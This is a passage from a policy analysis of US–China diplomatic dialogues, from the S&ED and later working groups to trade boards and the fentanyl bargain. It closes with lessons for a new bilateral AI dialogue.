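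How little Beijing loses by suspending a talk only partly explains which talks it suspends. It held back Colby's visit but did not cancel the maritime safety meeting in November 2026, although cancelling the meeting would have done Beijing little more harm.

*The channel is visible.* Visits by senior officials are natural targets for suspension. In 1995 China's air force commander cut short a trip to the United States because Washington had let Taiwan's president visit, and the defence minister postponed his trip until December 1996. But China suspended the cyber working group too, though few people outside government had heard of it, and a spokesman can make news of even an obscure group's suspension. Beijing has also tended to keep the most visible channel, meetings between presidents, as it did in Peru in 2024.

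Beijing may suspend talks it expects to resume easily, but the lengths of past breaks offer little evidence of this. The military exchanges stopped in 2008 resumed after about five months, while the defence ministers took ten months to hold a video call. Politics seems to affect the length of a break more than practical difficulty does.

Beijing sometimes suspends talks that are close in subject to its grievance. It stopped military contacts in response to arms sales, and talks on hacking in response to hacking charges. The suspensions of the human rights dialogue in 1999 and of the climate and drug talks in 2022 clearly don't fit this pattern. Both followed unusually serious shocks, the first the deaths of Chinese citizens and the second a visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the House. Beijing may start with related talks and extend the suspension to others when it is angrier, but two crises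 are not much evidence for that.

The two best rules seem to work together. Beijing mostly protects talks it needs, and among the rest it tends to suspend those closest to the dispute. The summit threat doesn't fit either rule, probably because it was only a threat. A government can threaten something it values if it expects the other side to give way, but it bears the full loss if it has to carry out the threat.

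### How exposed the AI talks are

Washington has promoted the AI dialogue harder in public, which adds to the risk of suspension, though Chinese officials' worries about AI reduce it. If Beijing stopped exchanges on testing models, it would lose about as little as it did by stopping climate meetings, and it may even prefer to reveal less. Losing the AI incident channel would matter far more, but closing it would have almost no effect until an incident occurred, so Beijing might underestimate the loss.

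The dialogue is also highly visible. The two presidents launched it, and the White House said publicly that it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Cancelling a session would attract wide attention, which makes it useful as a protest, but Xi would also be damaging something he had just agreed to. Officials could restart ordinary meetings fairly easily, which makes suspending them tempting but gives little indication of how long a break would last.

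How close AI talks are to the grievance depends on the dispute. They are much closer to chip controls than to arms sales, and the first AI session took place within the trade consultations. But Beijing confirmed another AI session after Washington's November chip rules, so a dispute over a closely related subject does not always lead to suspension. After an arms sale, discussion of human control over weapons would be the part of the AI agenda most at risk, because it is a military subject. The arms sales dispute may already have delayed some of that discussion. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told the Financial Times that Colby could use his trip to open talks on military uses of AI.

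After a modest arms sale to Taiwan, Beijing would probably hold back a Pentagon visit before it suspended the AI dialogue. The $14 billion package would be the largest ever, and could lead Beijing to suspend talks less closely related to Taiwan, including exchanges on testing AI models. Splitting the package might make each reaction smaller, but it would also give Beijing several occasions to react.

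## The rise and collapse of regular US–China dialogues

From 2006 to 2016, American and Chinese ministers met on a regular calendar. When a date is already set, a government that wants to protest has to cancel a meeting both presidents have publicly promised, whereas it can just leave an invitation unanswered if officials must arrange each meeting separately, as they mostly have since 2018. Beijing suspended other contacts several times between 2006 and 2016 but never broke off the main dialogue. The system had still collapsed by 2018, and Washington did more than Beijing to end it.

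### Setting the calendar

The two governments had discussed trade in a joint commission since 1983, with the commerce secretary and the trade representative leading the American side. Henry Paulson, who became Treasury secretary in 2006, thought this was not enough. In a memoir quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED)* (2015), he complained of "perhaps a hundred diffuse low-level exchanges". Each American department lobbied its Chinese counterpart separately and often achieved little, because Chinese ministries lacked the authority to make changes alone.

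Paulson's solution was to deal with a Chinese vice premier, who outranked the ministries. In September 2006, while Congress was threatening high tariffs over China's cheap currency, Presidents Bush and Hu created the Strategic Economic Dialogue. The dialogue met five times between December 2006 and December 2008. It was meant to add a senior forum to the existing talks and build trust through progress on immediate problems, according to Project Syndicate's *The benefits of US-China strategic economic dialogue*.

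Robert Zoellick, then deputy secretary of state, began a separate forum for diplomats, the Senior Dialogue, in 2005. He and his successor, John Negroponte, met the Chinese diplomat Dai Bingguo about twice a year to discuss subjects such as Iran, Darfur and Taiwan. The two governments could not agree on the forum's name, and Beijing translated it as the "Strategic Dialogue", according to China-US Focus.

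In April 2009 Barack Obama and Hu merged the two forums into the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, or S&ED. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Dai led its strategic track, while Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner and Vice Premier Wang Qishan led the economic one. The S&ED met once a year, alternating between Washington and Beijing, for eight rounds.

The S&ED was also much larger. Nearly 200 American officials went to Beijing in May 2010 (Zhu and Fu, 2010, *U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue 2010*), and about 400 Chinese officials, including 13 ministers, came to Washington in June 2015. Before the first round, Wilder (2009), in *The U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue*, warned that a large annual summit could become "more of a media event", and could not see why the governments had given up meeting twice a year. During a round of the earlier Senior Dialogue, Negroponte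 had visited Dai's home province, a trip that would be hard to arrange for a delegation of 200.

### Many subjects, one date

Without a deadline, a Chinese diplomat could indefinitely put off answering an American request for, for example, regular consultations about Central Asia, a subject that would never reach a president's agenda. The annual meeting provided a deadline. Both governments wanted a list of outcomes to publish, so their agencies had to propose some. If ministries disagreed, the co-chairs could step in, because the presidents had authorized them to coordinate the agencies. Once the consultations were on the published list, officials were publicly committed to holding them.

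This process included separate talks on particular regions and subjects. According to the strategic track's list for May 2012, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2012), officials planned new rounds of talks on Africa, Latin America, South Asia and Central Asia, and agreed to consult on the Middle East. They also promised a human rights dialogue that summer and a meeting of legal experts the following year.

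They agreed to all this during a serious diplomatic dispute. Chen Guangcheng, a blind legal activist who had escaped from house arrest, had taken refuge in the American embassy in Beijing and left on 2 May, the day before the round opened. The two governments were still arguing over his future while their delegations met, yet they kept human rights and law on the list.

The annual meeting also continued through disputes over arms sales and hacking. Beijing hosted the May 2010 round while its military exchanges with the United States were suspended, and the July 2014 round two months after it had suspended the cyber working group. It protested by suspending smaller contacts, while talks on other subjects continued.

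This looks like compartmentalization, but the regular schedule of meetings may not be the only reason cooperation continued. Both governments wanted more trade and investment in those years, and relations were better than they later became. Wang Yi could argue that cooperation survived only because the wider relationship had not yet deteriorated enough to end it. The dialogue probably helped most on subjects that neither government cared enough about to fight over.

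Putting the talks on a single calendar protected small subjects from individual disputes, but it also exposed them all to one political decision. If a new president dropped the annual meeting, the consultations on Central Asia would lose their deadline even though nobody objected to them.

### Did the talks produce results?

Wilder, who had recently left the Bush White House, credited Paulson's dialogue with helping to avert a trade war. He wrote that China's currency rose 20 per cent against the dollar between the first and last rounds. That figure looks too high for those two years and fits better with the whole period since July 2005, when China loosened the currency's peg to the dollar, a year before Paulson took office. Wilder also gave the Senior Dialogue partial credit for tighter Chinese controls on arms sales to Iran, and noted that China sent army engineers to the peacekeeping mission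 in Darfur in 2007. We can confirm that China sent the engineers, but not how much the talks influenced that decision.

The record of the investment treaty negotiations is clearer. The governments announced them at the June 2008 round, then paused them until the United States had finished a new model treaty in 2012. In July 2013 China agreed to negotiate on the basis of a "negative list", under which it could discriminate against American investors only in the sectors listed. A year later the two sides aimed to settle the main articles by the end of 2014, but missed that target. They exchanged their first lists in June 2015, and China promised a better one by September. The annual meeting kept the negotiations moving, but the governments never signed a treaty.

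Critics thought the S&ED encouraged officials to count talks as results. The Congressional Research Service reported complaints that the outcome lists repeated old promises and did not always show whether China had kept them. It also cited a 2013 CSIS report, which argued that ceremony had overwhelmed substance and that the need to announce something each year distracted from long-term work. China's Beijing Review (2012) tends to support the critics, since its list of the strategic track's achievements in the 2012 round began with "promoting high-level exchanges and communication", followed by maintaining various dialogues.

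By the last round in June 2016, analysts in both countries wanted an overhaul. Paulson had designed the forum to bring in people with more power, but it had "too many bureaucrats with too little power", according to the South China Morning Post's *Building a better table*.

Officials who ran the talks said critics were judging the wrong thing. Nathan Sheets, a Treasury under secretary, called the S&ED "not an event, but rather a mechanism", sustained by daily contact between the two governments. Paulson argued that preparing for the talks forced each government to decide its priorities. After the first S&ED round, Clinton said the most telling progress was sometimes "less tangible", and described the many hours she had spent talking with Dai.

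Their defence is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can count the disputes that daily contact prevented. The CSIS report also disagreed with Paulson about the agencies, arguing that the unwieldy process got in the way of their work. Both could be right, since legal experts can meet without the senior leader needed to change currency policy.

The critics had the better case on hacking. American officials raised the theft of trade secrets at the June 2015 round, but China does not appear to have made any specific commitment. The annual meeting could keep a difficult subject on the agenda, but the cybercrime dialogue required an agreement between the two presidents that September.

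### The collapse of 2017 and 2018

In April 2017 Donald Trump met Xi at Mar-a-Lago, his Florida estate, and the two replaced the S&ED with four dialogues. Each was supposed to meet every year:

- diplomacy and security, including the defence secretary and a vice chairman of China's Central Military Commission;
- economics, led by the commerce and Treasury secretaries and a Chinese vice premier;
- law enforcement and cybersecurity, led by the attorney general, the homeland security secretary and China's public security minister;
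- social and cultural matters, led by the secretary of state and a Chinese vice premier.

Tiezzi (2023) points out in *The Rise and Fall of China-US Dialogues* that this was, on paper, the largest programme of cabinet-level talks the two countries had ever planned. It also looked less vulnerable than the S&ED, because one dialogue could fail without stopping the other three.

The presidents also gave their officials 100 days to make progress on trade. An "early harvest" of agreements followed in May, and Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said it had accomplished more than "the whole history of U.S.-China relations on trade", according to Crowell & Moring's *Looking past the U.S.-China 100-day plan* (2017). China reopened its market to American beef after 14 years.

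The economic dialogue met in Washington on 19 July, at the end of the 100 days. The American side cancelled its press conference that day and the Chinese side then cancelled its own, according to the South China Morning Post's *US and China talks in Washington end in deadlock*. Fortune (2017) reported that the meeting ended with no joint statement and no new access to the Chinese market. Ross and Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin issued a five-paragraph statement, and two of the paragraphs thanked the Chinese delegation, according to Palmer (2017) in *The big China meeting with the 'un-Trumpian' ending*.

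Steel was a large part of the trouble. At the last S&ED a year earlier, both governments had pledged to tackle excess steel capacity. A scholar quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *US and Chinese scholars take on the US-China economic dialogue* (2017) said the Americans were disappointed with China's cuts in steel output and walked away without agreeing on any results. They also denied Beijing a "process" win, meaning a joint press conference to celebrate having held talks. Ross and Mnuchin were in effect acting on the critics' case against the S&ED.

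Splitting the dialogue into four helped for a few months. The social and law enforcement dialogues both met that autumn, after the economic one had failed, but then they also lapsed, without any announcement. The White House had said in November that the talks were meant to prepare for Trump's visit to Beijing that month, so they lost much of their purpose after it.

Washington dropped the economic dialogue, complaining that China was not sincere about reform. Tiezzi writes that Beijing ended the security dialogue after the United States put sanctions on China's military for buying Russian weapons and approved another arms sale to Taiwan. Both decisions came in September 2018, but the two sides still held a second round of the security dialogue in Washington that November. They did not hold a third, and by 2019 no regular cabinet-level dialogue was left.

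Only the security dialogue looks like a case of linkage. Washington gave up the economic talks because it was unhappy with their results, and the social and law enforcement talks seem to have lapsed through neglect. An agreement to keep disputes over Taiwan out of other talks would not have kept any of these three going. The AI dialogue could end the same way if one government decided the meetings were useless.

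Washington did not get much more by insisting on results. In the trade agreement of January 2020, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American exports. It never made those purchases, according to research cited by the economist David Hebert in the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. and China created a new 'Trade Board'* (2026). Tiezzi fairly points out that the annual dialogues had not prevented the decline in relations, but their collapse did not produce a better way of settling disputes.

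Ordinary visits became harder to arrange after the regular dialogues collapsed. Antony Blinken's six predecessors as secretary of state had all visited China within six months of taking office. Blinken took almost two years and five months, partly because of the pandemic and then the balloon incident. Tiezzi wrote that neither side expected any result from his June 2023 visit beyond the visit itself. Such a meeting would have been routine when the dialogues were held regularly.

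### The working groups of 2023

The Biden administration did not try to rebuild the S&ED. In August 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and her Chinese counterpart set up a working group on commercial issues. It was to meet twice a year at vice-minister level and include company representatives, according to AllSides' *US, China Agree to Hold Regular Talks* (2023). Officials also began exchanging information about how the United States enforces its export controls. The Treasury set up separate groups on economics and finance the following month.

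These groups were narrower and met more often. The economic group held its fifth meeting in Beijing in September 2024, about a year after it began. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade talks update*, American officials used that meeting to discuss poor countries' debts and to complain about Chinese overcapacity and Chinese companies' support for Russia's war in Ukraine. The group could discuss these issues without a summit or a delegation of several hundred people.

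Narrow groups avoid some of the S&ED's problems. A failed meeting on debt attracts little attention, and commerce officials can meet before the Treasury's agenda is ready. But cabinet secretaries had set up the groups, and a new administration had no particular reason to keep them. When Trump returned to office in 2025, his officials started over with their own negotiations.

### Trade consultations and the two boards

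Those negotiations began in Geneva in May 2025, during a tariff war. They produced a joint US–China statement on trade, the first in many years according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025). By September 2026 Scott Bessent, Jamieson Greer and Vice Premier He Lifeng had reached the eighth round, which included the first AI session. The negotiations deal with urgent business, such as tariffs and the truce that both presidents extended to 10 January 2027, and officials have often held them just before a summit.

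At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up two permanent bodies. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the Board of Trade manages trade in "non-sensitive" goods, and the Board of Investment is a forum for investment problems. Semafor's *China agrees to trade board with US* reported that Greer suggested the investment board would work like a "firefighter". Evenett's *The missing deliverable* (2026) found no official document that month defining what the trade board would do.

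The boards' goals are much more modest than those of Paulson, who wanted China to open its markets and let its currency rise. Greer said Washington had accepted there would be no "giant comprehensive reform" in China, according to The Star's *US to seek public comment on which Chinese goods qualify* (2026). The trade board instead identifies about $30 billion of goods from each country, such as Chinese toys and American almonds, for possible tariff cuts.

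Greer also hoped to protect that trade from other disputes. He said the two governments could treat the goods as "a class unto themselves" when future trade measures come up, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. This compartmentalization within trade has a good chance of working because the governments left out everything either considers sensitive. AI officials would find it harder to draw up such a list.

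Trivium China (2026), a research firm, thought the trade board could settle problems quietly without turning every round into a summit. The board's two pages of working procedures, which Washington published on 27 September according to Global Trade Alert (2026), partly support this. Deputies must meet at least every quarter and their principals "whenever necessary", though the two sides may increase or reduce the number of meetings. But Hebert complained that the procedures do not specify who sets the agenda, whether both sides must agree to a decision, or who judges whether a promise has been kept.

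The board held its first meeting by video on 13 November. China's commerce ministry called the talks constructive but announced no agreement, according to The Straits Times' *China, US discuss tariffs, farm trade ahead of Xi-Trump meeting* (2026). Beijing says Washington must carry out the tariff cuts before China buys more American farm goods, so each side's concession depends on the other's even inside the trade board. China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) reported that the Shenzhen summit brought no tariff changes either.

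The argument about results has already returned. In an August comment, the US-China Business Council asked for "measurable commercial outcomes" from the board (USCBC 2026). That is a reasonable request for a board that deals with trade in goods such as almonds and toys, because tariffs are easy to check. But Chinese purchases of American farm goods other than soybeans were heading for a seven-year low in 2026, and if Washington judges the board only by sales figures, it may abandon it for the same reason it abandoned the economic dialogue in 2017.

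### Dependence on leaders and individual officials

| Mechanism | Who led it | Planned meetings | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Dialogue, 2005–08 | US deputy secretary of state and a Chinese state councillor or senior diplomat | About twice a year | Merged into the S&ED |
| Strategic Economic Dialogue, 2006–08 | US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier | Twice a year | Merged into the S&ED |
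| S&ED, 2009–16 | Two cabinet secretaries and two senior Chinese officials | Once a year | Replaced by four dialogues |
| Four dialogues, 2017–18 | Cabinet secretaries and senior Chinese officials | Once a year each | Lapsed |
| Working groups, from 2023 | Mostly vice ministers and under secretaries | Twice a year for the commercial group | Overtaken by new talks in 2025 |
| Trade consultations, from 2025 | Bessent, Greer and He | No fixed dates | Eight rounds by September 2026 |
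| Board of Trade, from 2026 | Bessent, Greer and He, with deputies below them | Deputies at least quarterly | First met in November 2026 |

The S&ED depended little on particular people. By 2013 all four of its original co-chairs had left their posts and Xi had replaced Hu, but their successors continued the annual meetings. It could not, however, survive a president who doubted its value. The working groups depended less on presidents from day to day, but they did not remain the main channel after Biden's term.

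Today's arrangements depend heavily on a few people. Bessent, Greer and He run both the trade consultations and the Board of Trade, and Bessent also speaks for the AI dialogue. If Bessent left office, Washington would have to replace its leading negotiator on trade and AI at once. But having the same people in charge makes agreement easier, because they can settle connected problems without waiting for other departments. They can also more easily exchange concessions on one subject for concessions on another.

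The presidents matter even more. The Straits Times reported that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem. Trump has two years left in office. The two leaders also promised an action plan for their "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That plan could put the working-level talks on their own schedule, or it could just list more intentions for the next summit.

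The meetings of the trade board's deputies are the closest thing to the old calendar of regular dialogues. Under their own rule, the deputies should meet again by about mid-February 2027, after the tariff truce is due to expire. If they meet even though the truce has lapsed or Washington has approved the arms package for Taiwan, the board will have shown some independence from the presidents' relationship. It showed a little in November, when its farm talks went ahead despite the new chip rules.

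## Fentanyl cooperation as an explicit bargain

American and Chinese drug officials set up an intelligence exchange in 2002, but by February 2026 they had met only 11 times, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). Drug cooperation never had many scheduled meetings to sustain it, and since 2018 the two governments have kept it going largely by exchanging concessions. China has acted against fentanyl and its precursors, the chemicals traffickers use to make it. In return, Washington has postponed a tariff increase, taken a police laboratory off a blacklist and halved a tariff it had imposed over fentanyl.

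| Stage | What China did | What the United States did | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 – May 2019 | Controlled all fentanyl-type drugs | Postponed a tariff increase | Either side, but only Washington did |
| 2020 | – | Blacklisted a police laboratory over Xinjiang | Washington |
| August 2022 | Suspended drug cooperation | – | Beijing |
| November 2023 | Agreed to resume cooperation | Took the laboratory off the blacklist | Either side |
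| 2024 | Joined a working group and controlled three fentanyl precursors | Joined the working group and left the laboratory off the list | Either side |
| February – March 2025 | – | Imposed a 10% tariff, then doubled it | Washington |
| June 2025 | Announced controls on two more precursors | Kept the tariff | Beijing |
| October – November 2025 | Required licences to export 13 chemicals to North America | Halved the tariff | Either side |
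| February 2026 | – | Lost the rest of the tariff in the Supreme Court | Washington, but only under another law |
| May – September 2026 | Restricted exports of five more chemicals | Asked for further controls | Beijing |

### The 2019 controls

In 2016 and 2017, 97 per cent of the high-purity fentanyl that American officers seized from shipments into the United States came from China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). China already controlled fentanyl, but a chemist could alter the molecule slightly and sell an uncontrolled version. In Buenos Aires in December 2018, Xi promised Trump that China would close this gap, and Trump postponed a planned tariff increase. From 1 May 2019, China controlled the whole class of fentanyl-related drugs, defined by chemical structure.

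Trump raised the tariffs nine days later, when the trade talks went badly. Beijing kept its new controls anyway. They worked, and the State Department reported in 2025 that "almost no fentanyl" had since entered the United States directly from China.

Production moved to Mexico, where criminal groups made fentanyl from Chinese precursors. Washington now needed Beijing to promise controls on those precursors, which was harder than promising to ban fentanyl. In *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*, testimony prepared for a congressional hearing, Zoe Liu (2026) explains that the industry that makes these precursors also supplies makers of medicines, plastics and textiles. China could ban illicit fentanyl outright, but it could not ban much of its chemical trade.

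### A police laboratory for a working group

In 2020 the United States put the Institute of Forensic Science, part of China's Ministry of Public Security, on its Entity List, which meant American companies needed a licence to supply it. Reuters' *Biden removes sanctions from Chinese institute in push for fentanyl help* (2023) says the institute was listed over alleged abuses against Uyghurs and other minorities. But the listing also covered the address of China's National Narcotics Laboratory, so Chinese officials could object to it on drug-control grounds. Qin Gang, then China's ambassador in Washington, called it "shocking" that the United States would ask for more help on fentanyl while sanctioning the institute.

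Beijing suspended drug cooperation in August 2022, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. That March, UN member states had placed three more fentanyl precursors under international control, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2023). China belongs to the 1988 UN drug convention and was supposed to adopt the same controls, but did not until September 2024.

China made the institute's removal from the list a condition for resuming cooperation. Matthew Axelrod, the Commerce Department official in charge of export enforcement, told Congress that China had been "not willing" to cooperate until the institute was removed, according to the South China Morning Post's *China ‘not willing’ to cooperate on fentanyl crisis until institute was removed*. The State Department called the listing "a barrier", Ching (2023) reports in *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl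 Cooperation*. Washington removed the institute on 16 November 2023, the day after Biden and Xi met at Woodside.

The official notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Removal* (2023), does not mention fentanyl and makes no finding about Xinjiang. It explains that the committee in charge of the list must vote unanimously to remove an organisation but needs only a majority to add one. Under these rules, Washington could reverse its concession more easily than it had made it.

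The two governments described the trade differently. Chinese experts quoted by Yu (2023), in *US removes Chinese institutions from 'Entity List' over narcotics*, said Washington was correcting its own error, which implied that Beijing owed nothing in return. Senator Blackburn's office, in a letter, accused the administration of handing the Chinese Communist Party "a victory". The White House drug policy office defended the decision and told senators that American and Chinese interests on drugs "align" (ONDCP (2024)). Beijing's insistence on a concession suggests that they do not align closely. China has reasons to suppress drug crime, but it reports little fentanyl abuse at home, so its interest is much weaker than America's.

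Beijing began carrying out its side of the bargain within days. Its narcotics commission warned Chinese companies about selling drug-making chemicals, and Axelrod later said that some had stopped operating. The new working group met in Beijing on 30 January 2024. Washington sent the head of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and officials from four departments, according to the White House's *Background Press Call on the Counternarcotics Working Group Trip to Beijing* (2024).

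In April 2024 experts told a House committee that there was little evidence of Chinese commitment to cooperating on fentanyl, according to The Star's *China is subsidising global fentanyl supply, says report by US congressional panel* (2024). This was a fair criticism at the time, because China had not yet controlled the three precursors. It did so on 1 September, along with four other substances. Even then, Washington had made concessions partly in return for something the UN convention already required China to do.

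### The fentanyl tariff

On 1 February 2025 Trump ordered an additional 10 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, accusing Beijing of failing to stop the suppliers of fentanyl precursors, and in March he raised it to 20 per cent. This gave him a new penalty that he could offer to remove, whereas Biden had given up a sanction that an earlier administration had imposed for other reasons.

Beijing complained that the tariffs had "dealt a heavy blow" to drug cooperation. But in June, with the tariffs still at 20 per cent, it announced controls on two more precursors. American pressure may have produced this step, or China may simply have been adding the last precursors on the UN list that it did not yet control.

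When Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October, Trump said he would halve the fentanyl tariff to 10 per cent, which by his count lowered the total tariff on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 per cent, according to Mediafax's *Întâlnire Trump-Xi Jinping*. In exchange, China would stop the flow of fentanyl precursors to the United States. But the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists that commitment alongside others on rare earths and on Chinese retaliation against American chip companies, so it is impossible to tell how much of the tariff cut was in exchange for drug control.

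Within two weeks China began to require licences for exports of 13 chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico. The White House had also reported that China promised to control certain other chemicals "to all destinations in the world". Liu points out that exporting the 13 chemicals to other countries did not require the same licences, so a trafficker could presumably order them through a fourth country.

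In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that Trump could not use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose tariffs. The Congressional Research Service says the ruling covered the tariffs he had imposed on Chinese goods under that law. The remaining 10 per cent fentanyl tariff therefore ended without Beijing doing anything in return. In May The Spokesman-Review's *China restricts chemical exports to U.S. in fentanyl crackdown* still described a 10 per cent fentanyl tariff as in force. The Research Service is probably right, because the order that created the tariff relied on the emergency law.

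If the tariff had been Beijing's only reason to cooperate, we would expect its cooperation to have slowed after the ruling. Instead, Beijing restricted exports of three more precursors in May, a week after Trump visited, and two more in September, around Xi's visit to Washington. But Trump still had other tariff powers, and Huld writes in *The Xi-Trump Summit* that the two sides appeared in May to have settled how he would restore the tariffs he had lost. Beijing also wanted to preserve the trade truce and a good atmosphere for the summits, and may have kept cooperating on drugs for that reason.

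The drug provisions of the 2026 summits were mostly reports of progress and requests for more. In May the White House spoke of the need to "build on progress" against precursors, according to Fox News (2026). In September it welcomed China's control of orphines, another family of synthetic opioids, and urged Beijing to schedule the newly restricted chemicals permanently, according to Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Scheduling puts a chemical on a legal control list, a stronger measure than licensing its export to three countries. In Shenzhen in November, Xi said drug cooperation could deepen on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", Global Times reported. That wording would let Beijing slow down if it felt badly treated, but it didn't specify what Beijing wanted in return for cooperating.

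### Arrests, precursors and seizures

Chinese police have acted on several American tips. In November 2024 the US Justice Department announced charges against Hubei Aoks, a Chinese chemical company. The department said that China's Ministry of Public Security had reported arrests and the company's dissolution. In August 2026 a Chinese court convicted two men of trafficking precursors abroad, three years after the DEA supplied the information.

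The best-publicised case involved chemicals for synthetic cannabinoids, laboratory-made drugs that imitate cannabis, rather than for fentanyl, according to Xinhua. The American buyers had allegedly supplied the finished drugs to prisoners. American officials gave China information on two suspects in May 2026, and Chinese police arrested 21 people in mid-August. The White House included the arrests among the achievements of the September summit.

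The August case does show progress on another American complaint. In March 2025 the State Department said that China often failed to act against companies selling precursors that were not on any control list, and called its enforcement "uneven and opaque". The August case involved such chemicals. CCTV noted in September 2026 that earlier announcements of joint cases had rarely mentioned them.

Enforcement was still weak, and Chinese authorities had failed for years to stop a state-owned seller. ProPublica reported that a Chinese prison had owned a chemical company for at least eight years while the company's websites offered illegal drugs to Americans. The State Department has said it has no evidence that Beijing deliberately directs drug shipments to the United States.

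There are no public data on how much precursor leaves China for the drug trade. Liu found little public evidence of refused export licences, customs seizures, closed companies or blocked payments, which would be the best signs that the new rules were working. Some indirect evidence comes from the DEA, which thinks that some Chinese companies may have become reluctant to sell controlled precursors abroad and that many fentanyl makers in Mexico may be struggling to get key ingredients. In April 2026, however, Jamieson Greer spoke of only "incremental progress" (The Washington Times (2026)).

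American border officers seized about 27,000 pounds of fentanyl in the year to September 2023, 21,900 pounds the next year and 11,500 pounds in the first 11 months of the year after that. Seizures may have fallen because less fentanyl was crossing the border or because officers were finding a smaller share of it. Seizures had almost doubled between 2022 and 2023 while overdose deaths from all drugs fell slightly, so seizures are a poor guide to the harm fentanyl does.

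### Why the fall in deaths does not prove that the bargain worked

Deaths involving synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, fell from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024, according to US government figures that Liu cites. The provisional count for 2025 was 37,393. If the bargain caused even a small part of this decline, it saved thousands of lives.

But the decline in deaths began too early for the bargain to have started it. The worst 12 months on record, with 77,695 deaths, ran from July 2022 to June 2023, and Beijing had suspended drug cooperation for almost all of that time. Deaths were already falling when Washington took the laboratory off its list. China controlled the three overdue precursors ten months later, and the first fentanyl tariff came five months after that. About 70 per cent of the drop between 2023 and 2025 had come by 2024, before any fentanyl tariff.

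Chinese action might still have contributed to the fall in deaths. Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues argued in *Science* in January 2026 that the illicit fentanyl trade suffered a supply shock from mid- or late 2023, possibly because of Chinese action on precursors. According to Liu's summary, the evidence includes data from the United States and Canada, reports of shortages and changes in purity. A shortage would help explain why deaths fell so quickly. But if it began in mid-2023, it too preceded the November deal.

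We can credit the bargain only if we can show that Chinese action reduced the supply of fentanyl, that the smaller supply reduced deaths, and that China acted because of what Washington had offered. Each is plausible, but there are other explanations. Conflict among Mexican cartels or American policing could have reduced the supply. Deaths could have fallen because more Americans had access to naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, and to addiction treatment, and users may have become more careful. China might have controlled some precursors anyway, because the UN convention required it. Liu concludes that Chinese controls may have helped but that the evidence does not show how much, which seems right.

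### Did Washington buy cooperation or teach Beijing to withhold it?

The case for the bargain is that appeals to shared interest had achieved little. Between March 2022 and November 2023, China had a UN obligation to control three precursors and the United States repeatedly asked for its help, but China did not control them and broke off cooperation altogether. Within a year of the laboratory's removal, it had joined the working group and controlled all three. In November 2025, less than two weeks after the tariff cut, China introduced the North American export licences, which no treaty required.

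Washington's concession in 2023 was also fairly small, but the loss fell on Uyghurs while Americans benefited. To reduce drug deaths in the United States, Washington gave up a sanction it had imposed on behalf of Uyghurs. Other Chinese organisations under human rights sanctions could reasonably hope that Washington would one day trade theirs away too.

Critics can point to Axelrod's testimony. Beijing suspended drug cooperation because of Taiwan, then received a concession unrelated to Taiwan for resuming it. A Chinese official could conclude that suspending talks wins concessions. Beijing also introduced the later controls in batches of 13, three and two chemicals, each close to a presidential meeting, as if it were holding some back for the next one. A more innocent explanation is that traffickers switch to new chemicals when governments restrict the old ones, so regulators have to keep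 adding to the list.

CCTV's commentary supports the critics in one respect. It observed that many of the publicly known joint cases began with American requests, and quoted Zhang Li, a Chinese drug policy scholar, as saying that Washington had a very strong need for China's help. A government that sees cooperation this way is likely to expect something in return.

Beijing's later behaviour is more reassuring, because it passed up good opportunities to suspend drug cooperation again. This suggests that it had not learned to use suspension to win concessions. When Washington approved arms sales to Taiwan in 2024, Beijing put off nuclear consultations and refused a meeting of defence ministers, but it kept working on drugs. In January 2026, a month after Washington announced $11 billion in arms for Taiwan, the FBI and China's Ministry of Public Security set up a new working group on drugs.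 The intelligence exchange met in February, the same month Beijing cancelled discussions about Elbridge Colby's visit.

The critics are therefore right about 2022 and 2023, but their prediction has not been very accurate since. Trading tariff relief for cooperation may even have protected that cooperation from disputes over Taiwan, because Beijing now risked losing the relief if it stopped cooperating. However, there has not yet been a shock as large as Pelosi's visit to test this.

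Washington also created an obstacle that it could bargain with. It imposed a 20 per cent tariff, then offered to halve it in exchange for Chinese action on fentanyl. Chinese officials who complain about this have a point, although their own government had done much the same by suspending cooperation.

### What a bargain over AI could copy

The two governments could easily include AI in a wider bargain, since the same officials already handle AI and trade. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists tariff cuts, drug cooperation and the AI dialogue one after another, but does not present any of them as given in exchange for another.

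Each side of a drug bargain can see much of what the other delivers, an advantage that AI talks mostly lack. When China controls a precursor, it publishes an order naming the chemical and the date the rule takes effect. American laboratories can then test seized drugs for signs that producers have changed their ingredients. Even with this information, nobody can say how much the fentanyl bargain achieved.

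Washington can tell whether Chinese officials attend AI talks, but not whether they are candid. If a Chinese delegation explained how its institutes test a model for hacking skill but left out the most effective test, the Americans would probably never find out. The Chinese would have the same difficulty with an American presentation. If Washington offered concessions in return for good faith, it would in practice be rewarding attendance.

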